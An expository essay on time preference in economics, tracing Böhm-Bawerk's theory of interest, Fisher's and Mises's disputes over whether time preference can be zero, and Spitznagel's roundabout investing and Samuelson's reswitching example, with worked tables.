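# Time preference: from Austrian capital theory to discounting the far future

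## Böhm-Bawerk's three reasons why present goods are worth more than future goods

Time preference means valuing a good or a satisfaction more when it comes sooner. Economists have used the idea since the nineteenth century to explain why interest exists and how much people save. Philosophers have argued over the related question of whether anyone ought to care less about well-being because it is further in the future.

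If someone lends £100 today and gets back £105 in a year, the extra £5 is interest, and the rate is 5 per cent. The loan also puts a price on future money, since £105 due in a year trades for £100 now. Calculating that price is called discounting, and the result is the present value of the future sum. At 5 per cent, one divides by 1.05 for every year of waiting, so £100 due next year is worth £95.24 today, and £100 due in twenty years is worth only £37.69.

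Part of the interest on most loans compensates the lender for the risk of default rather than for waiting. Suppose a lender expects one borrower in ten never to pay. A promise of £105 in a year is then worth about as much as a certain £94.50 in a year, which at 5 per cent is worth £90 today. Waiting accounts for £5 of the reduction from £105, and the risk of default accounts for the other £10. The Austrian economist Eugen von Böhm-Bawerk, in *The Positive Theory of Capital* (1889), strictly separated these two deductions. He valued a lottery ticket with one chance in a hundred of winning £100 at £1, and he regarded such markdowns as a premium for risk with no causal connection to interest. He wanted to explain the discount on a payment that nobody doubts, such as a bill the Rothschilds have accepted.

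Böhm-Bawerk treats a loan as an exchange of present pounds for next year's pounds, with interest as the premium on the present ones. He had already rejected the obvious explanation for the premium, that capital is productive. If a machine will turn out £105 worth of cloth next year, its productivity explains why people pay for it, but not why buyers don't bid its price up to £105 today. Something must make next year's cloth worth less today than cloth available now.

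Value here means marginal utility, the benefit a person gets from one more unit of a good, which usually falls as they have more of it. Böhm-Bawerk valued future goods the same way, based on wants and supplies at the time the goods will arrive. For example, a brewer who orders ice in January for delivery in July values it by how scarce ice will be in July, even if it is plentiful in January. Böhm-Bawerk gave three reasons why future goods, valued this way, are regularly worth less than present ones.

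### Better provision later, and a poor view of the future

Some people, such as a peasant after a failed harvest or a young doctor without patients, are short of goods now and expect to have more later. An extra shilling does more for them today than it will in a few years, so they promise a larger sum later in return for a smaller one now. This need not be a mistake, because someone who cared equally about every year of their life would make the same trade.

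Many people instead expect to be poorer later. A clerk of fifty who earns £100 a year and expects a pension of £30 at sixty would benefit more from spending an extra shilling then than now. But he can save today's shilling until he is sixty, so it is worth at least as much to him as one that arrives then, and it may be worth slightly more because he could need it in an emergency before then. In Böhm-Bawerk's example, £100 in five years' time will bring 1,000 units of benefit, and there is a one in ten chance of an earlier need in which the money would bring 1,200. Having the £100 now is therefore worth 1,020 units. Only people who cannot keep their goods for later, such as a fruit merchant with a store full of grapes at harvest, value future goods more highly than present ones.

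This argument assumes that goods can be stored cheaply. Bernholz (1993), in *The Importance of Böhm-Bawerk's Theory of Capital and Interest*, finds it unconvincing because storage is costly and not always possible. The argument also fails to explain why a whole economy, rather than particular people in it such as young doctors, should expect to be better off later.

The second reason is that people undervalue future pleasures and pains, even if their circumstances will never change. Böhm-Bawerk thought everybody did this to some degree, and he offered three explanations, though he left the final judgment to psychologists. First, people imagine their future wants incompletely and so leave some out of account. Second, they give in to temptation, as when a man spends his salary on payday knowing he will go short for the rest of the month. Third, they may die before they are paid, so a cheque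 for £10,000 payable on one's hundredth birthday would fetch very little today. Böhm-Bawerk gave mortality the least weight. He thought a healthy middle-aged man would not discount £100 due next year for fear of dying, but would discount a payment due in twenty or fifty years.

Of these grounds, poor imagination and weak will are failings by the person's own standards, but an allowance for death is sensible. Böhm-Bawerk compared this allowance to the deduction for doubtful payment that he had excluded from the theory of interest. Ludwig von Mises, a later Austrian economist, dropped psychological reasons altogether.

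People's underestimation of future pleasures does not follow a regular scale. Someone may value a pleasure now much more than the same pleasure next week, but hardly distinguish between two distant dates. Trade is needed to turn such valuations into a single yearly rate. If £100 now bought £105 in one year but £120 in two years, dealers would borrow for one year at a time and lend for two until the discrepancy closed.

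Better provision in the future and underestimation of future benefits reinforce each other. If an extra unit brings a person a benefit of 100 now and 80 in a more comfortable future, the gap is 20. If that person also underestimates future benefits by an eighth, the 80 seems like 70 and the gap grows to 30.

### The fishermen and the month's labour

The third reason, which Böhm-Bawerk called the technical superiority of present goods, concerns production. Labour usually yields more when people first make tools or other intermediate goods and get the final product later. The investor Mark Spitznagel has since applied this idea, called roundabout production, to finance.

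The German economist Wilhelm Roscher had given the example of a tribe that lives on fish left in pools by the ebb tide. Each man catches three a day by hand and eats them. With a boat and a net he could catch thirty, but they would take a month to make, and he would have nothing to eat in the meantime. One man borrows ninety fish, promising to return 180, and lives on them while he builds. The following month he catches 900 fish instead of ninety, which leaves him 720 after he repays the loan. The ninety fish were worth more to him than the 180 he gave back because they freed a month of his labour for a slower and far more productive method.

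Böhm-Bawerk regarded this as the main support for his theory and tried to prove it with a table. A month's labour in 1888 yields 100 units of product if the worker wants them at once, 200 if the process lasts a year, 280 if it lasts two, and so on up to 500 after seven. A month's labour that becomes available in 1889 yields the same series a year later. He then chose, at random, the value a person in 1888 would place on one unit in each year. That value falls from 5 to 1, partly because he assumed the person was growing better off and partly because the person underestimates the future. Multiplying units by value gives the following totals, with the highest in each column in bold.

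| Product ready in | Units from labour of 1888 | Value of one unit | Total value, labour of 1888 | Labour of 1889 | Labour of 1890 | Labour of 1891 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1888 | 100 | 5 | 500 | – | – | – |
| 1889 | 200 | 3.8 | 760 | 380 | – | – |
| 1890 | 280 | 3 | **840** | 600 | 300 | – |
| 1891 | 350 | 2.2 | 770 | 616 | 440 | 220 |
| 1892 | 400 | 2 | 800 | 700 | 560 | 400 |
| 1893 | 440 | 1.8 | 792 | **720** | **630** | 504 |
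| 1894 | 470 | 1.5 | 705 | 660 | 600 | **525** |
| 1895 | 500 | 1 | 500 | 470 | 440 | 400 |

A sensible owner puts the labour to its most valuable use, so only the highest figure counts. That figure is 840 for labour available in 1888, and 720, 630 and 525 for labour available in each of the next three years, so earlier labour is worth more. When Böhm-Bawerk removed the underestimation of the future from the figures, the highest values became 940, 880, 800 and 700, and the order stayed the same.

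In Böhm-Bawerk's general proof, whichever year gives the labour of 1889 its most valuable product, the labour of 1888 will have more units ready in that same year, because it has had a year longer to work. He concluded that the earlier labour's advantage follows from the greater yield of longer methods alone, whatever numbers one puts in the table.

### Why 30 and 25 make 30

Technical superiority does not add to the effect of the other two causes. If need and underestimation together would give present goods an advantage of 30 per cent, and technical superiority alone would give them 25 per cent, the total advantage is 30 per cent, not 55.

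Böhm-Bawerk argued that neither underestimating the future nor having greater needs today adds to the productive advantage of present goods. Underestimation reduces both sides of the comparison in the same proportion. If a month's labour now yields 200 units for next year and a month's labour next year yields 100, someone who marks all of next year's benefits down by a tenth will value these at 180 and 90, and the ratio is still two to one. Present need adds nothing because the owner of a good has to pick one use for it. Nobody can eat a fish today and also live on it next month while building a boat, so its value comes from the better of the two uses.

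Different people prefer present goods for different reasons. The poor need them immediately, and the careless think only of the present. A prudent man with £10,000 does not intend to spend it all this year, but he would still refuse to exchange it for £10,000 next year, because having the money now lets him provide better for the future. Böhm-Bawerk thought these different reasons together explained why the premium on present goods is nearly universal.

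The market sets the size of the premium on present goods. In Böhm-Bawerk's illustration, ten potential borrowers are willing to give between 102 and 300 of next year's units for 100 now, and ten potential lenders are willing to accept between 99 and 110. The price settles between 106 and 107, a premium of about 6½ per cent. Even a lender who would have accepted 100 then asks for the market premium, so a positive interest rate does not show that everyone in the market prefers present goods to future ones.

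### Fisher's objection

The American economist Irving Fisher, in *The Rate of Interest* (1907), accepted better provision and underestimation and worked them into his own account of "impatience". He spent most of a chapter attacking technical superiority, and thanked Böhm-Bawerk in the preface for reading and criticising that chapter. The French economist Adolphe Landry and the statistician Ladislaus von Bortkiewicz came to much the same conclusion in the same years.

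Fisher began by reversing the assumption about output, so that longer processes yield less than short ones, while still assuming that the value of a unit falls over time. The owner then uses each year's labour immediately, so the labour of 1888 is worth 100 × 5, or 500, and the labour of 1889 is worth 100 × 3.8, or 380. The earlier labour is also worth more if output rises for two years and then falls. This result doesn't depend on longer processes yielding more, because the labour of 1888 can go through whatever process suits the labour of 1889 best and finish a year sooner, when each unit is worth more.

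He then removed the falling values. In this version, a unit is worth 5 in every year, so nobody expects to be better off or underestimates the future. Outputs stay the same up to the seven-year process, which yields 500 units, then decline slowly for longer processes, to 490, 480 and 460. The totals around the peak are as follows:

| Product ready in | Total value, labour of 1888 | Labour of 1889 | Labour of 1890 | Labour of 1891 |
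|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1894 | 2,350 | 2,200 | 2,000 | 1,750 |
| 1895 | **2,500** | 2,350 | 2,200 | 2,000 |
| 1896 | 2,450 | **2,500** | 2,350 | 2,200 |
| 1897 | 2,400 | 2,450 | **2,500** | 2,350 |
| 1898 | 2,300 | 2,400 | 2,450 | **2,500** |

Each month's labour goes into a seven-year process and is worth 2,500. Long methods are as productive as before, but labour available earlier is no longer worth more than labour available later.

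Böhm-Bawerk's general proof compares what a month's labour from 1888 and a month's labour from 1889 yield in the same calendar year, and it works only if output keeps rising with every extra year of production. Once output peaks, the older labour no longer yields more in every year. In 1896, for example, the labour of 1888 gives 490 units and the labour of 1889 gives 500. Böhm-Bawerk did assume that output always rises. But if a unit also never loses value, a longer process is always better, so no process is best. He saw this and set the case aside as contrary to all experience. A most valuable process exists only if output stops rising or the value of a unit eventually falls. If output stops rising while units hold their value, early labour has no advantage. If the value of a unit falls, people are either growing better off or underestimating the future, so one of the other two causes is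 already present.

### How far the reply succeeds

Böhm-Bawerk answered this objection in the original book. If goods were worth the same in all years, people would see that long processes yield more and would shift labour and stocks towards the future. Goods would then become scarce in the present and plentiful in the future, which would restore the difference in provision. He argued that technical superiority can therefore create that difference and doesn't depend on it. The fisherman is a fair example, since his catch rises from ninety fish a month to 900 only because he built the boat.

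Fisher thought this conceded the point, because if long processes lead to interest only by making people poorer now and richer later, they have no effect independent of that difference in provision. *Is Equilibrium Enough and Was Stigler Wrong?* (Cohen 2011), a study of the whole dispute, quotes the long reply that Böhm-Bawerk published in 1912, in which he admitted that his example was "not conclusive for an independent influence of the third reason". He still held that a complete list of causes had to include technical superiority. In *The Theory of Interest* (1930), Fisher found nothing in the reply that changed the main argument.

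Fisher was right that the productivity of longer methods is not enough, by itself, to make present goods worth more. But he went too far in calling technical superiority a delusion. Cohen notes that the word is strange coming from Fisher, whose own theory held that investment opportunities help set the interest rate. By 1930 Fisher was explaining that he had never denied a technical element in interest and had objected only to the use Böhm-Bawerk made of it. He wrote that the true element was already there in the plain list of outputs. Lengthening the process from four years to five raises the product from 400 units to 440, a gain of 10 per cent, and a sixth year adds a little under 7 per cent. At an interest rate of 7 per cent, with steady prices, an investor would stop at five years. In this account, people would have reason to keep lengthening production at the expense of present wants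 if there were no interest.

Bernholz concludes that in a growing economy, the yield of long production methods is enough for a positive interest rate even if nobody underestimates the future, because people save, output rises, and they really are better provided for later. This also explains why a whole economy should expect to be richer, which was a gap in Böhm-Bawerk's account. In an economy that stays the same size, a positive rate requires both productive long methods and underestimation of the future. Without underestimation, people would keep saving and the economy would grow, and if long methods weren't productive, people would wear out their equipment and the economy would shrink. A partial exception is a model of overlapping generations, in which total output is constant but each person's income rises over life, so individuals still expect to be better off later.

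Bernholz also considers what happens when a growing economy stops growing. With a fixed workforce and no new inventions, saving eventually equips every worker for the most productive method available, and further investment adds no output. If people then value present and future consumption equally, the interest rate falls to zero.

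## Fisher and Mises on whether time preference can be zero

Interest can fall to zero, as in Bernholz's economy that has stopped growing, only if people value an extra unit of goods equally now and later. Fisher thought they would in the right circumstances, but Mises thought nobody who acts at all could. They disagreed partly because they used "time preference" to mean different things.

### Fisher's impatience

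In *The Theory of Interest*, Fisher defined time preference, which he also called impatience, as the percentage by which a person's want for one more unit of goods now exceeds their present want for one more unit next year. If someone's want for an extra dollar today is 105 units, and their present want for an extra dollar next year is 100, their impatience is 5 per cent.

This definition covers any reason for valuing the present dollar more, whether weak will or an expectation of being richer. Impatience therefore changes with a person's circumstances and can even be negative. In winter, the owner of a strawberry patch might promise two boxes in six months for one box today. In strawberry season, he might give up two boxes for one in the winter.

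A small income usually makes people more impatient. Someone with a single loaf of bread would not put it aside for next year even at 1,000 per cent interest, because he would starve in the meantime. Fisher thought that poverty also weakens foresight and self-control. People who expect their income to rise, like Böhm-Bawerk's young doctor, are more impatient, and people who expect it to fall, like his clerk, are less so. Risk to their distant income leads people to save, but a strike or a war that threatens this year's income makes them want money now.

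People then borrow, lend and invest until their impatience matches the interest rate. Suppose the rate is 5 per cent and someone's impatience is 10 per cent. He borrows, which leaves him with more now and less later, so his impatience falls until it reaches 5 per cent. Someone whose impatience is 2 per cent lends until it rises to 5 per cent. Investors similarly stop when the last dollar they put in returns just 5 per cent. Fisher's example is a car owner, whose first repair might cost $10 and save $200. Each further repair saves less, and he stops at the one whose savings just cover its cost plus interest.

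### Hard-tack, figs and sheep

Fisher used three imaginary cases to show how far circumstances can determine the interest rate. In the first, shipwrecked sailors have nothing to live on but hard-tack, a dry biscuit that keeps indefinitely. One of them has 100,000 pounds of it. Nobody would borrow 100 pounds and repay 105 next year, because he could eat 100 pounds of his own store now and be only 100 pounds short later. Nobody would lend 100 pounds to get back 95 either, because he could keep the 100. The interest rate is therefore zero.

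If the sailors instead have figs, half of which rot each year, giving up 100 now provides only 50 next year, and the rate is −50 per cent. If they have a flock of sheep that yields 100 units of mutton and wool today or 110 next year, the rate is 10 per cent. Fisher concluded that a preference for present goods is not a necessary part of human nature and depends on how well people are provided for at each date.

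The sailors on the hard-tack island still differ in character, so a spendthrift eats quickly and a frugal man makes his store last. But the spendthrift stops when so little remains for later that an extra pound then would matter as much to him as an extra pound today. His impatience is then zero by Fisher's definition, even though he cares less about his later satisfaction. A person can therefore value an extra pound equally now and later without caring equally about satisfaction at both dates.

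Fisher did not think that circumstances always decide the rate. If everyone's impatience were fixed at 10 per cent, people would adjust their investments until they also returned 10 per cent. Usually both impatience and returns change, because the more income people postpone, the less each further postponement earns.

### What experiments measure

Experimenters usually measure impatience by offering people a choice between a smaller sum soon and a larger one later. In *Individual discount rates*, Matoušek, Havránek and Iršová (2022) combined many such experiments and, after correcting for a tendency to publish only plausible-looking results, found an average discount rate of about 33 per cent a year.

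The rate also depends on the length of the delay. In *Some empirical evidence on dynamic inconsistency* (1981), the economist Richard Thaler asked people how much they would want later instead of $15 now. The median answers were $20 after a month, $50 after a year and $100 after ten years. At the one-month rate, they would have wanted more than $470 after a year. The ten-year answer implies a rate of only about 21 per cent a year. Böhm-Bawerk had already suspected that people hardly distinguish between two distant dates.

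These figures combine several influences. Someone may ask for more because he expects to be richer next year, or because he doubts that the experimenter will pay. Such doubts could also explain part of the steep discount on short delays, since any delay raises them. Choices about money also differ from choices about consumption. Someone who can borrow at 8 per cent does best to choose the later sum whenever it pays more than 8 per cent, however much he wants to spend today, so his choice may reflect only the terms on which he can borrow. The experiments therefore measure something closer to Fisher's impatience than to a preference for early satisfaction in itself.

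### Mises's argument from action

Mises wanted a law without exceptions. Böhm-Bawerk had claimed only that future goods are worth less "as a rule", and in a German work of 1940, which Gunning (2005), in *Interest*, quotes in translation, Mises objected that the exceptions might then become the rule and interest might disappear. He gave his fullest argument in *Human Action* (1949), in a passage that the Mises Institute reprints as *Time and Time Preference*. It has three steps:

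1. Someone who consumes a good that would have kept shows that he prefers satisfaction now to satisfaction later.
2. Without this preference he would put off consuming it. Tomorrow he would face the same choice and put it off again, so he would never consume anything.
3. People do consume, and everything else they do also aims at some satisfaction. Every action therefore shows a preference for satisfaction sooner, other things being equal.

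Mises thought this followed from the concept of action, as a theorem follows from axioms, and so needed no support from psychology. He called this kind of reasoning praxeology. In his example, a man can invest $100 and have $104 in a year, and neither spending nor investing the money could count against the law. If the man spends it, he values $100 now more than $104 later. If he invests it, Mises concluded only that he values $100 now less than $104 later, not that he prefers later satisfaction.

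Mises built his theory of interest on this law. In his chapter *Interest*, he defined originary interest as the ratio between the value of satisfaction soon and the value of satisfaction later, which appears in markets as a discount on future goods. His followers call this the pure time preference theory of interest because it gives the productivity of capital no role. Böhm-Bawerk had already argued that productivity does not explain why a machine costs less than it will earn. In Mises's theory, only time preference explains it. A field that yields $100 a year for ever sells for $2,000 at an interest rate of 5 per cent, but if buyers did not discount the future at all, they would value the field above any finite price.

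Mises concluded that interest can never disappear. He rejected the idea that it would vanish once longer production methods stopped raising output, because people would still have to choose between satisfying nearer and more distant wants. Without originary interest, he wrote, they would give up an apple today for two apples in a thousand years. A law against interest payments would not abolish originary interest. Under such a law, a capitalist who leaves $100,000 invested only because it will be $105,000 next year would start spending it.

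This conclusion does not follow from a preference for early satisfaction alone. The spendthrift on the hard-tack island has that preference, but no sailor there will pay a premium to have hard-tack today rather than later. The economist Roger Garrison, in *In Defense of the Misesian Theory of Interest* (1979), replied that there are no loans on Fisher's islands and therefore no interest rate, only a physical rate of decay. He pointed out that if the island itself were washing into the sea at 20 per cent a year, nobody would speak of an interest rate of −20 per cent.

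Garrison is right that a rate of decay is not itself a rate of interest. But a new arrival on the fig island with nothing to eat could offer to return 60 figs next year, when a supply ship is due, for 100 now. Anyone whose spare figs would otherwise shrink to 50 would gain by accepting, and the loan would carry a negative interest rate. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing for Econlib (2005), makes the same point about a society that expects a famine, where people would gladly trade two pounds of food now for one pound next year. Garrison would count part of such a bargain as a storage fee, separate from interest. If that fee is excluded, the theory can still hold that originary interest is positive, but it no longer predicts that the borrower will return more than he received.

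### Ice, biscuits and an endless future

In winter, most people would rather have ice delivered next summer than today, which seems to contradict the law that people prefer a satisfaction sooner rather than later. Murray Rothbard, a follower of Mises, answered in *Man, Economy, and State with Power and Market* that ice in summer is a different good because it brings a different and greater satisfaction. The law applies only to the same satisfaction at two dates.

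This answer saves the law but makes it much less useful for explaining interest. Borrowers and lenders exchange money or physical goods, which often bring different satisfactions at different dates. Whenever someone prefers to have a thing later, a defender of the law can say that the satisfactions differ, so no choice could be an exception. But then we cannot predict from the law alone whether a loan of ice or grain will carry a premium.

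A harder case for Mises is someone with 100 biscuits to eat over two days. He cares equally about both days and enjoys each biscuit a little less than the one before it that day, so he eats fifty a day. If he saved one more today, he would give up his fiftieth biscuit for a fifty-first tomorrow, which he would enjoy less. Falling marginal utility is enough to make him eat today, so the first step of Mises's argument fails. In Caplan's smaller version, a perfectly patient man with two bananas eats one on each of two days.

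One version of Mises's argument takes account of this. Once a man has satisfied his most urgent desire today, he must choose between his second most urgent desire today and his most urgent desire tomorrow. If he chooses today's, Mises said, he shows time preference. This is a better test, but an even split of the biscuits doesn't meet it. Eating more than fifty on the first day would be evidence of time preference, provided the man is equally hungry on both days.

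A commenter on the Econlib article gives an Austrian reply, using the example of a man stranded with a fixed stock of goods who uses a little less in each period until nothing is left. This man has time preference, but the commenter gives no reason why everyone must behave like him. The commenter also treats nobody's planning for an endless future as a form of time preference. But someone who plans only thirty years ahead can still care equally about each of those years.

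Mises's argument is strongest when the stock is finite and the future is endless. A perfectly patient person with 100 biscuits would do better to eat five a day for twenty days than ten a day for ten, and better still to eat one a day for a hundred. He can improve any plan for eating the biscuits by spreading them more thinly, but the limit of these improvements is to eat nothing, which is the worst plan of all. In this case he really would have no best time to start eating.

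In *Zero time preference and eternal postponement of consumption*, Pavel Potužák argues, against Mises, that a person without time preference would still consume something now. This holds even with an endless future, if savings earn a return and marginal utility falls quickly enough. Suppose someone has $100,000 earning 4 per cent a year, and doubling his spending cuts the benefit of an extra dollar to a quarter of what it was. If he cares equally about every year, his best plan is to spend about $1,940 in the first year and increase that by roughly 2 per cent annually. His savings grow at the same pace and never run out. He spends some of his money now because an extra dollar benefits him much more now than it will when he is rich.

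### Two meanings of zero

The American economist Frank Knight took zero time preference to mean preferring to consume the same amount in every period. By this standard, a man who eats sixty biscuits in one period and forty in the next has positive time preference, one who splits them evenly has none, and one who eats forty and then sixty has negative time preference. For Mises, all three have positive time preference because they all act, and only someone who did nothing at all would have none. Knight considered Mises's version of the idea meaningless.

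Garrison (2002), in *Capital, Interest, and Professor Kirzner*, compares Knight's zero time preference to zero on the Fahrenheit scale, a point chosen for convenience, and Mises's to zero on the Kelvin scale, where molecules stop moving. He argues that constant consumption has no clear meaning when people consume many different goods, and that it need not be connected to their goals. He adds that Knight's test may give no answer if consumption rises for some years and then falls.

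These are real difficulties for Knight, but the comparison also exposes a problem for Mises. We can't tell whether water will freeze just from knowing that the temperature is above absolute zero. Similarly, time preference in Mises's sense is compatible with any pattern of consumption, as Garrison accepts, including one in which a person saves most of his goods for later, so we can't infer from it that present goods will sell at a premium.

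It is also unclear how such a preference could have a size. A choice shows only that someone ranks one thing above another, so it gives us no units like the degrees on Kelvin's scale. In Block, Barnett and Salerno (2006), *The relationship between wealth or income and time preference is empirical*, Block and Barnett conclude that time preference, strictly speaking, has no "rate" and cannot rise or fall, though all three authors still believe that it is always positive. But if Block and Barnett are right, it is hard to see how Mises could define originary interest as a ratio of values.

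### Nozick's criticism and the dispute among Austrians

The philosopher Robert Nozick questioned in *On Austrian methodology* (1977) whether acting now shows that a person prefers now to later. A person might not care whether he does something today or tomorrow, and simply do it today. He might also act today because the opportunity will be gone tomorrow. Even if he prefers to have a particular good sooner when he acts to get it, he may have no such preference about other goods, or about the same good at other times.

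*Nozick on Time Preference*, a Mises Wire column, answers each point. Mises denied that an action can show indifference, since to choose something is to prefer it. His argument was only about goods that can be saved for later, so it doesn't apply to fleeting opportunities. In the Austrian view, people have preferences only when they act, so it makes no sense to ask what someone prefers between actions.

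The reply about fleeting opportunities is fair to the passage Nozick was criticising, but it leaves out many of the actions that Mises's law is meant to cover. The reply about indifference works only by definition. If taking one of two identical biscuits counts as preferring it, then eating now also counts as preferring now, but it doesn't follow that the person would pay extra to have the biscuit today, and interest is such an extra payment. If preferences exist only at the moment of action, Mises's law does not provide the lasting preference that seems necessary to explain why people discount the future year after year.

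Nozick accepted that people have time preference, but he gave a biological explanation for it. Animals cannot work out the chance that they will die before a reward arrives, so evolution may have given them a tendency to discount delayed rewards. If humans inherited this tendency and also calculate the risks for themselves, they discount twice for the same danger. *Nozick Once Again*, a Mises Wire column, calls this speculation and adds that people have no obligation to discount at whatever rate helped their ancestors survive.

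Austrian economists have also disputed the theory among themselves. Jörg Guido Hülsmann argued in 2002 that Mises had not explained why a product sells for more than the labour and materials that went into it. Gunning defended Mises but acknowledged that market interest "cannot be logically derived solely from individual time preference". Such interest also requires a market, and people who differ in their preferences or opportunities.

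Mateusz Machaj revived the argument in *Money, Interest and the Structure of Production* (2017). He accepted time preference as part of a theory of action but saw no way to derive a surplus of money from it. A businessman who prefers satisfaction sooner might still pay 100 today for materials and sell the product for 100 or even 95 tomorrow. Machaj also thought the theory required unrealistic conditions, such as unchanged circumstances and no uncertainty about the future.

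Manish (2018), in *A Brief Defense of Mises's Conception of Time Preference*, replies that action presupposes an uncertain future, because someone who knew what would happen would have nothing to choose. If every action shows time preference, time preference exists under uncertainty too. As for the surplus, a businessman who expects materials to bring in 100 a year from now is further from enjoying that money than if he had it today, so he and his competitors will pay less than 100 for them.

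The argument about the surplus assumes that the money will bring him the same satisfaction next year as now. If he expects to be much poorer by then, each unit will be worth more to him, and he might pay the full 100 for materials, provided this were as safe as keeping the money. Mises's phrase "other things being equal" excludes this case, but a theory of actual interest rates has to account for it.

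Topan and Păun (2013), in *A Note on Two Erroneous Ways of Defending the Pure Time Preference*, find a logical gap in the claim that a person without time preference would never consume. If people don't always prefer satisfaction sooner, it follows only that they sometimes don't, and they can still consume on other occasions. A reply in the same journal, *Comment on "A Note on Two Erroneous Ways"* (2013), argues that Mises presupposed time preference in such arguments rather than deriving it from them. If so, his passage about endless postponement illustrates the law of time preference without proving it.

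Igor Wysocki (2025), in *Some Bad and Better Reasons why Time Preference Must Always be Positive*, agrees with Mises's conclusion but finds that nobody has shown how it follows from the concept of action. Wysocki bases it instead on the philosopher Derek Parfit's view of personal identity. People's memories, intentions and character change over time, so they are less psychologically connected to themselves in the distant future than to themselves next week, which may explain why they care less about distant satisfactions. Unlike the law Mises wanted, this explanation depends on facts about human psychology.

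## Roundabout production, interest-rate policy and Spitznagel's The Dao of Capital

Mark Spitznagel, an American fund manager, bases his investment method on Austrian ideas about time preference and roundabout production. In 2007 he founded Universa Investments, a hedge fund that sells protection against stock-market crashes. It buys put options, which give their owner the right to sell at a fixed price and cost little when that price is far below the market. Cendrowski (2013), in *Waiting for the next stock market crash*, describes a trade from April 2010, when the S&P 500 index of large American companies was around 1,200. Universa paid about $2 each for puts that would pay off if the index fell below 1,100 by their expiry in May. On 6 May the market plunged for twenty minutes, and Universa sold the puts for more than $60 each.

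Most such options expire worthless. Institutional Investor reports that Universa's main fund loses a little in most months but gained 120 per cent in 2008. Clients combine it with a much larger holding of shares. Spitznagel told Fortune (2024) that the whole point of the protection is to let them own more shares than they otherwise would.

### Losing now to gain later

The central advice of Spitznagel's *The Dao of Capital* (2013) is to accept a worse position now for a stronger one later. He learned this from Everett Klipp, a Chicago grain trader who took small losses quickly and distrusted anyone in a hurry for profits. Spitznagel sees the same pattern in forests, where young conifers grow slowly and lose the fertile ground to faster broad-leaved trees. The conifers survive on rocky, exposed land where few other trees can, and their seeds spread to better land after fire clears it.

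Spitznagel also draws on Martin Faustmann, a German forester who worked out in 1849 what bare forest land is worth if its owner replants after every harvest. Suppose each planting costs $10 and produces timber that sells for $100 forty years later. At an interest rate of 3 per cent, the land is worth about $30. At 6 per cent, it is worth slightly less than nothing, because the planting cost, with interest, grows to $103 by the harvest.

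Spitznagel's model businessman is Henry Ford, who kept reinvesting profits in machinery and the assembly line instead of taking them out. Ford's success shows that this can be profitable, but not how often it is, because books rarely use founders who reinvested for years and then failed as examples.

Patience ordinarily earns the market rate of interest, but Spitznagel expects it to earn more because so few people have it. His chapter *Time Preference* calls this patient approach "nearly impossible to implement" because people naturally favour the immediate, but says an investor who overcomes this tendency can exploit it in others. Investors who want quick gains pay too much during a boom and sell too cheaply in a crash.

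This is impatience roughly as Böhm-Bawerk and Fisher described it, a trait some people have more of than others. Spitznagel admires Mises above all other economists, but Mises's law that everyone who acts has time preference could not explain why one investor waits and another doesn't.

Roundabout investing also differs from roundabout production. Roscher's fisherman catches more fish once he has built a boat, but an investor who holds put options until a crash produces nothing. His profit comes from whoever sold him the options. If the options are overpriced, he loses money over time, however patient he is. The method therefore depends on markets underestimating crashes, and Spitznagel argues that central banking causes them to do so.

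### Cheap credit without saving

The Austrian theory of the business cycle, which Mises began and Friedrich Hayek developed, starts with households deciding to save more. They spend less today, which frees workers and materials. They also have more to lend, so the interest rate falls. Firms respond by starting longer projects, which the freed workers can carry out, and the households will have savings to spend when the products arrive.

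Now suppose the central bank lowers the rate although nobody wants to save more. Firms see the same low rate and start the same long projects. But households have not chosen to put off spending, and a lower return on savings may even lead them to spend more. Builders and shops then compete for the same workers and materials, and costs rise. The central bank can keep the projects going for longer by supplying credit ever faster, at the risk of inflation. Once it stops, the rate goes back up and firms abandon the projects that are no longer profitable. Austrians call such projects malinvestment, meaning investment that is profitable only at an interest rate that people's saving does not support.

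Suppose two projects each cost 100. A project's net present value is the present value of what it pays, minus its cost.

| Project | Yearly return | Net present value at 6% | Net present value at 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pays 108 after one year | 8% | +1.9 | +4.9 |
| Pays 163 after ten years | 5% | −9.0 | +21.3 |

At 6 per cent only the one-year project is worth starting. At 3 per cent both are, and the ten-year project looks much better despite its lower yearly return, because the 108 from the one-year project could earn only 3 per cent for the remaining nine years and would grow to about 141.

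If a firm pays for the ten-year project with one-year loans, and the rate returns to 6 per cent after the first year, its debt will reach 174 by the time it receives 163. A firm that had borrowed for all ten years at 3 per cent would owe only 134. The lender would then bear the loss, and the firm could still make a profit unless its costs rose. Whichever way the firm borrows, if households are willing to wait only at 6 per cent, the project wastes about 9 of the 100 spent on it, even if the firm finishes on time.

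Spitznagel compares the central bank to American foresters who put out every small fire. In a book excerpt published by Institutional Investor, he blames this policy for the Yellowstone fires of 1988, which burned or damaged nearly 800,000 acres. He thinks rate cuts and bailouts likewise keep weak firms alive until a much larger collapse, and he calls the U.S. government's 2008 bank rescue completely unnecessary.

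In the same excerpt, Spitznagel departs from the usual Austrian account by describing malinvestment as too much capital that pays off immediately and too little roundabout capital. In 2013 he told Cendrowski it was odd that very low rates were leading companies to hoard cash and pay dividends instead of borrowing to grow. In the two-project example, low rates have the opposite effect. He may be right that low rates drive investors to chase quick returns, but if too many long projects and too many short ones both count as malinvestment, it is hard to say what evidence would contradict the theory.

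### Samuelson's example

The usual account also assumes that a lower interest rate favours longer methods of production. The American economist Paul Samuelson showed in *A Summing Up* (1966) that it need not. In his example, a firm can make the same product in two ways. The single-stage method uses 7 units of labour two periods before the product is ready. The split method uses 2 units three periods before and another 6 units one period before. If each unit of labour costs 1 and the firm pays interest on its wages until it sells the product, the total costs are as follows:

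| Interest rate per period | Single-stage method | Split method | Cheaper method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 7.00 | 8.00 | Single-stage |
| 50% | 15.75 | 15.75 | Equal |
| 75% | 21.44 | 21.22 | Split |
| 100% | 28.00 | 28.00 | Equal |
| 150% | 43.75 | 46.25 | Single-stage |

The split method is cheaper only at interest rates between 50 and 100 per cent per period. Above 100 per cent, interest on its 2 early units of labour makes it more expensive. Below 50 per cent, interest matters less, and the firm prefers the method that uses 7 units of labour rather than 8. If a period lasts ten years, 50 and 100 per cent correspond to about 4.1 and 7.2 per cent a year.

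As the rate falls from 150 per cent to zero, the firm switches from the single-stage method to the split method and then back. Either method could count as more roundabout. The split method begins earlier, but its labour is applied on average only one and a half periods before the product is finished, against two for the single-stage method. Under either ranking, one of the two switches is to the less roundabout method, which contradicts the theory that a lower rate leads firms to choose more roundabout production.

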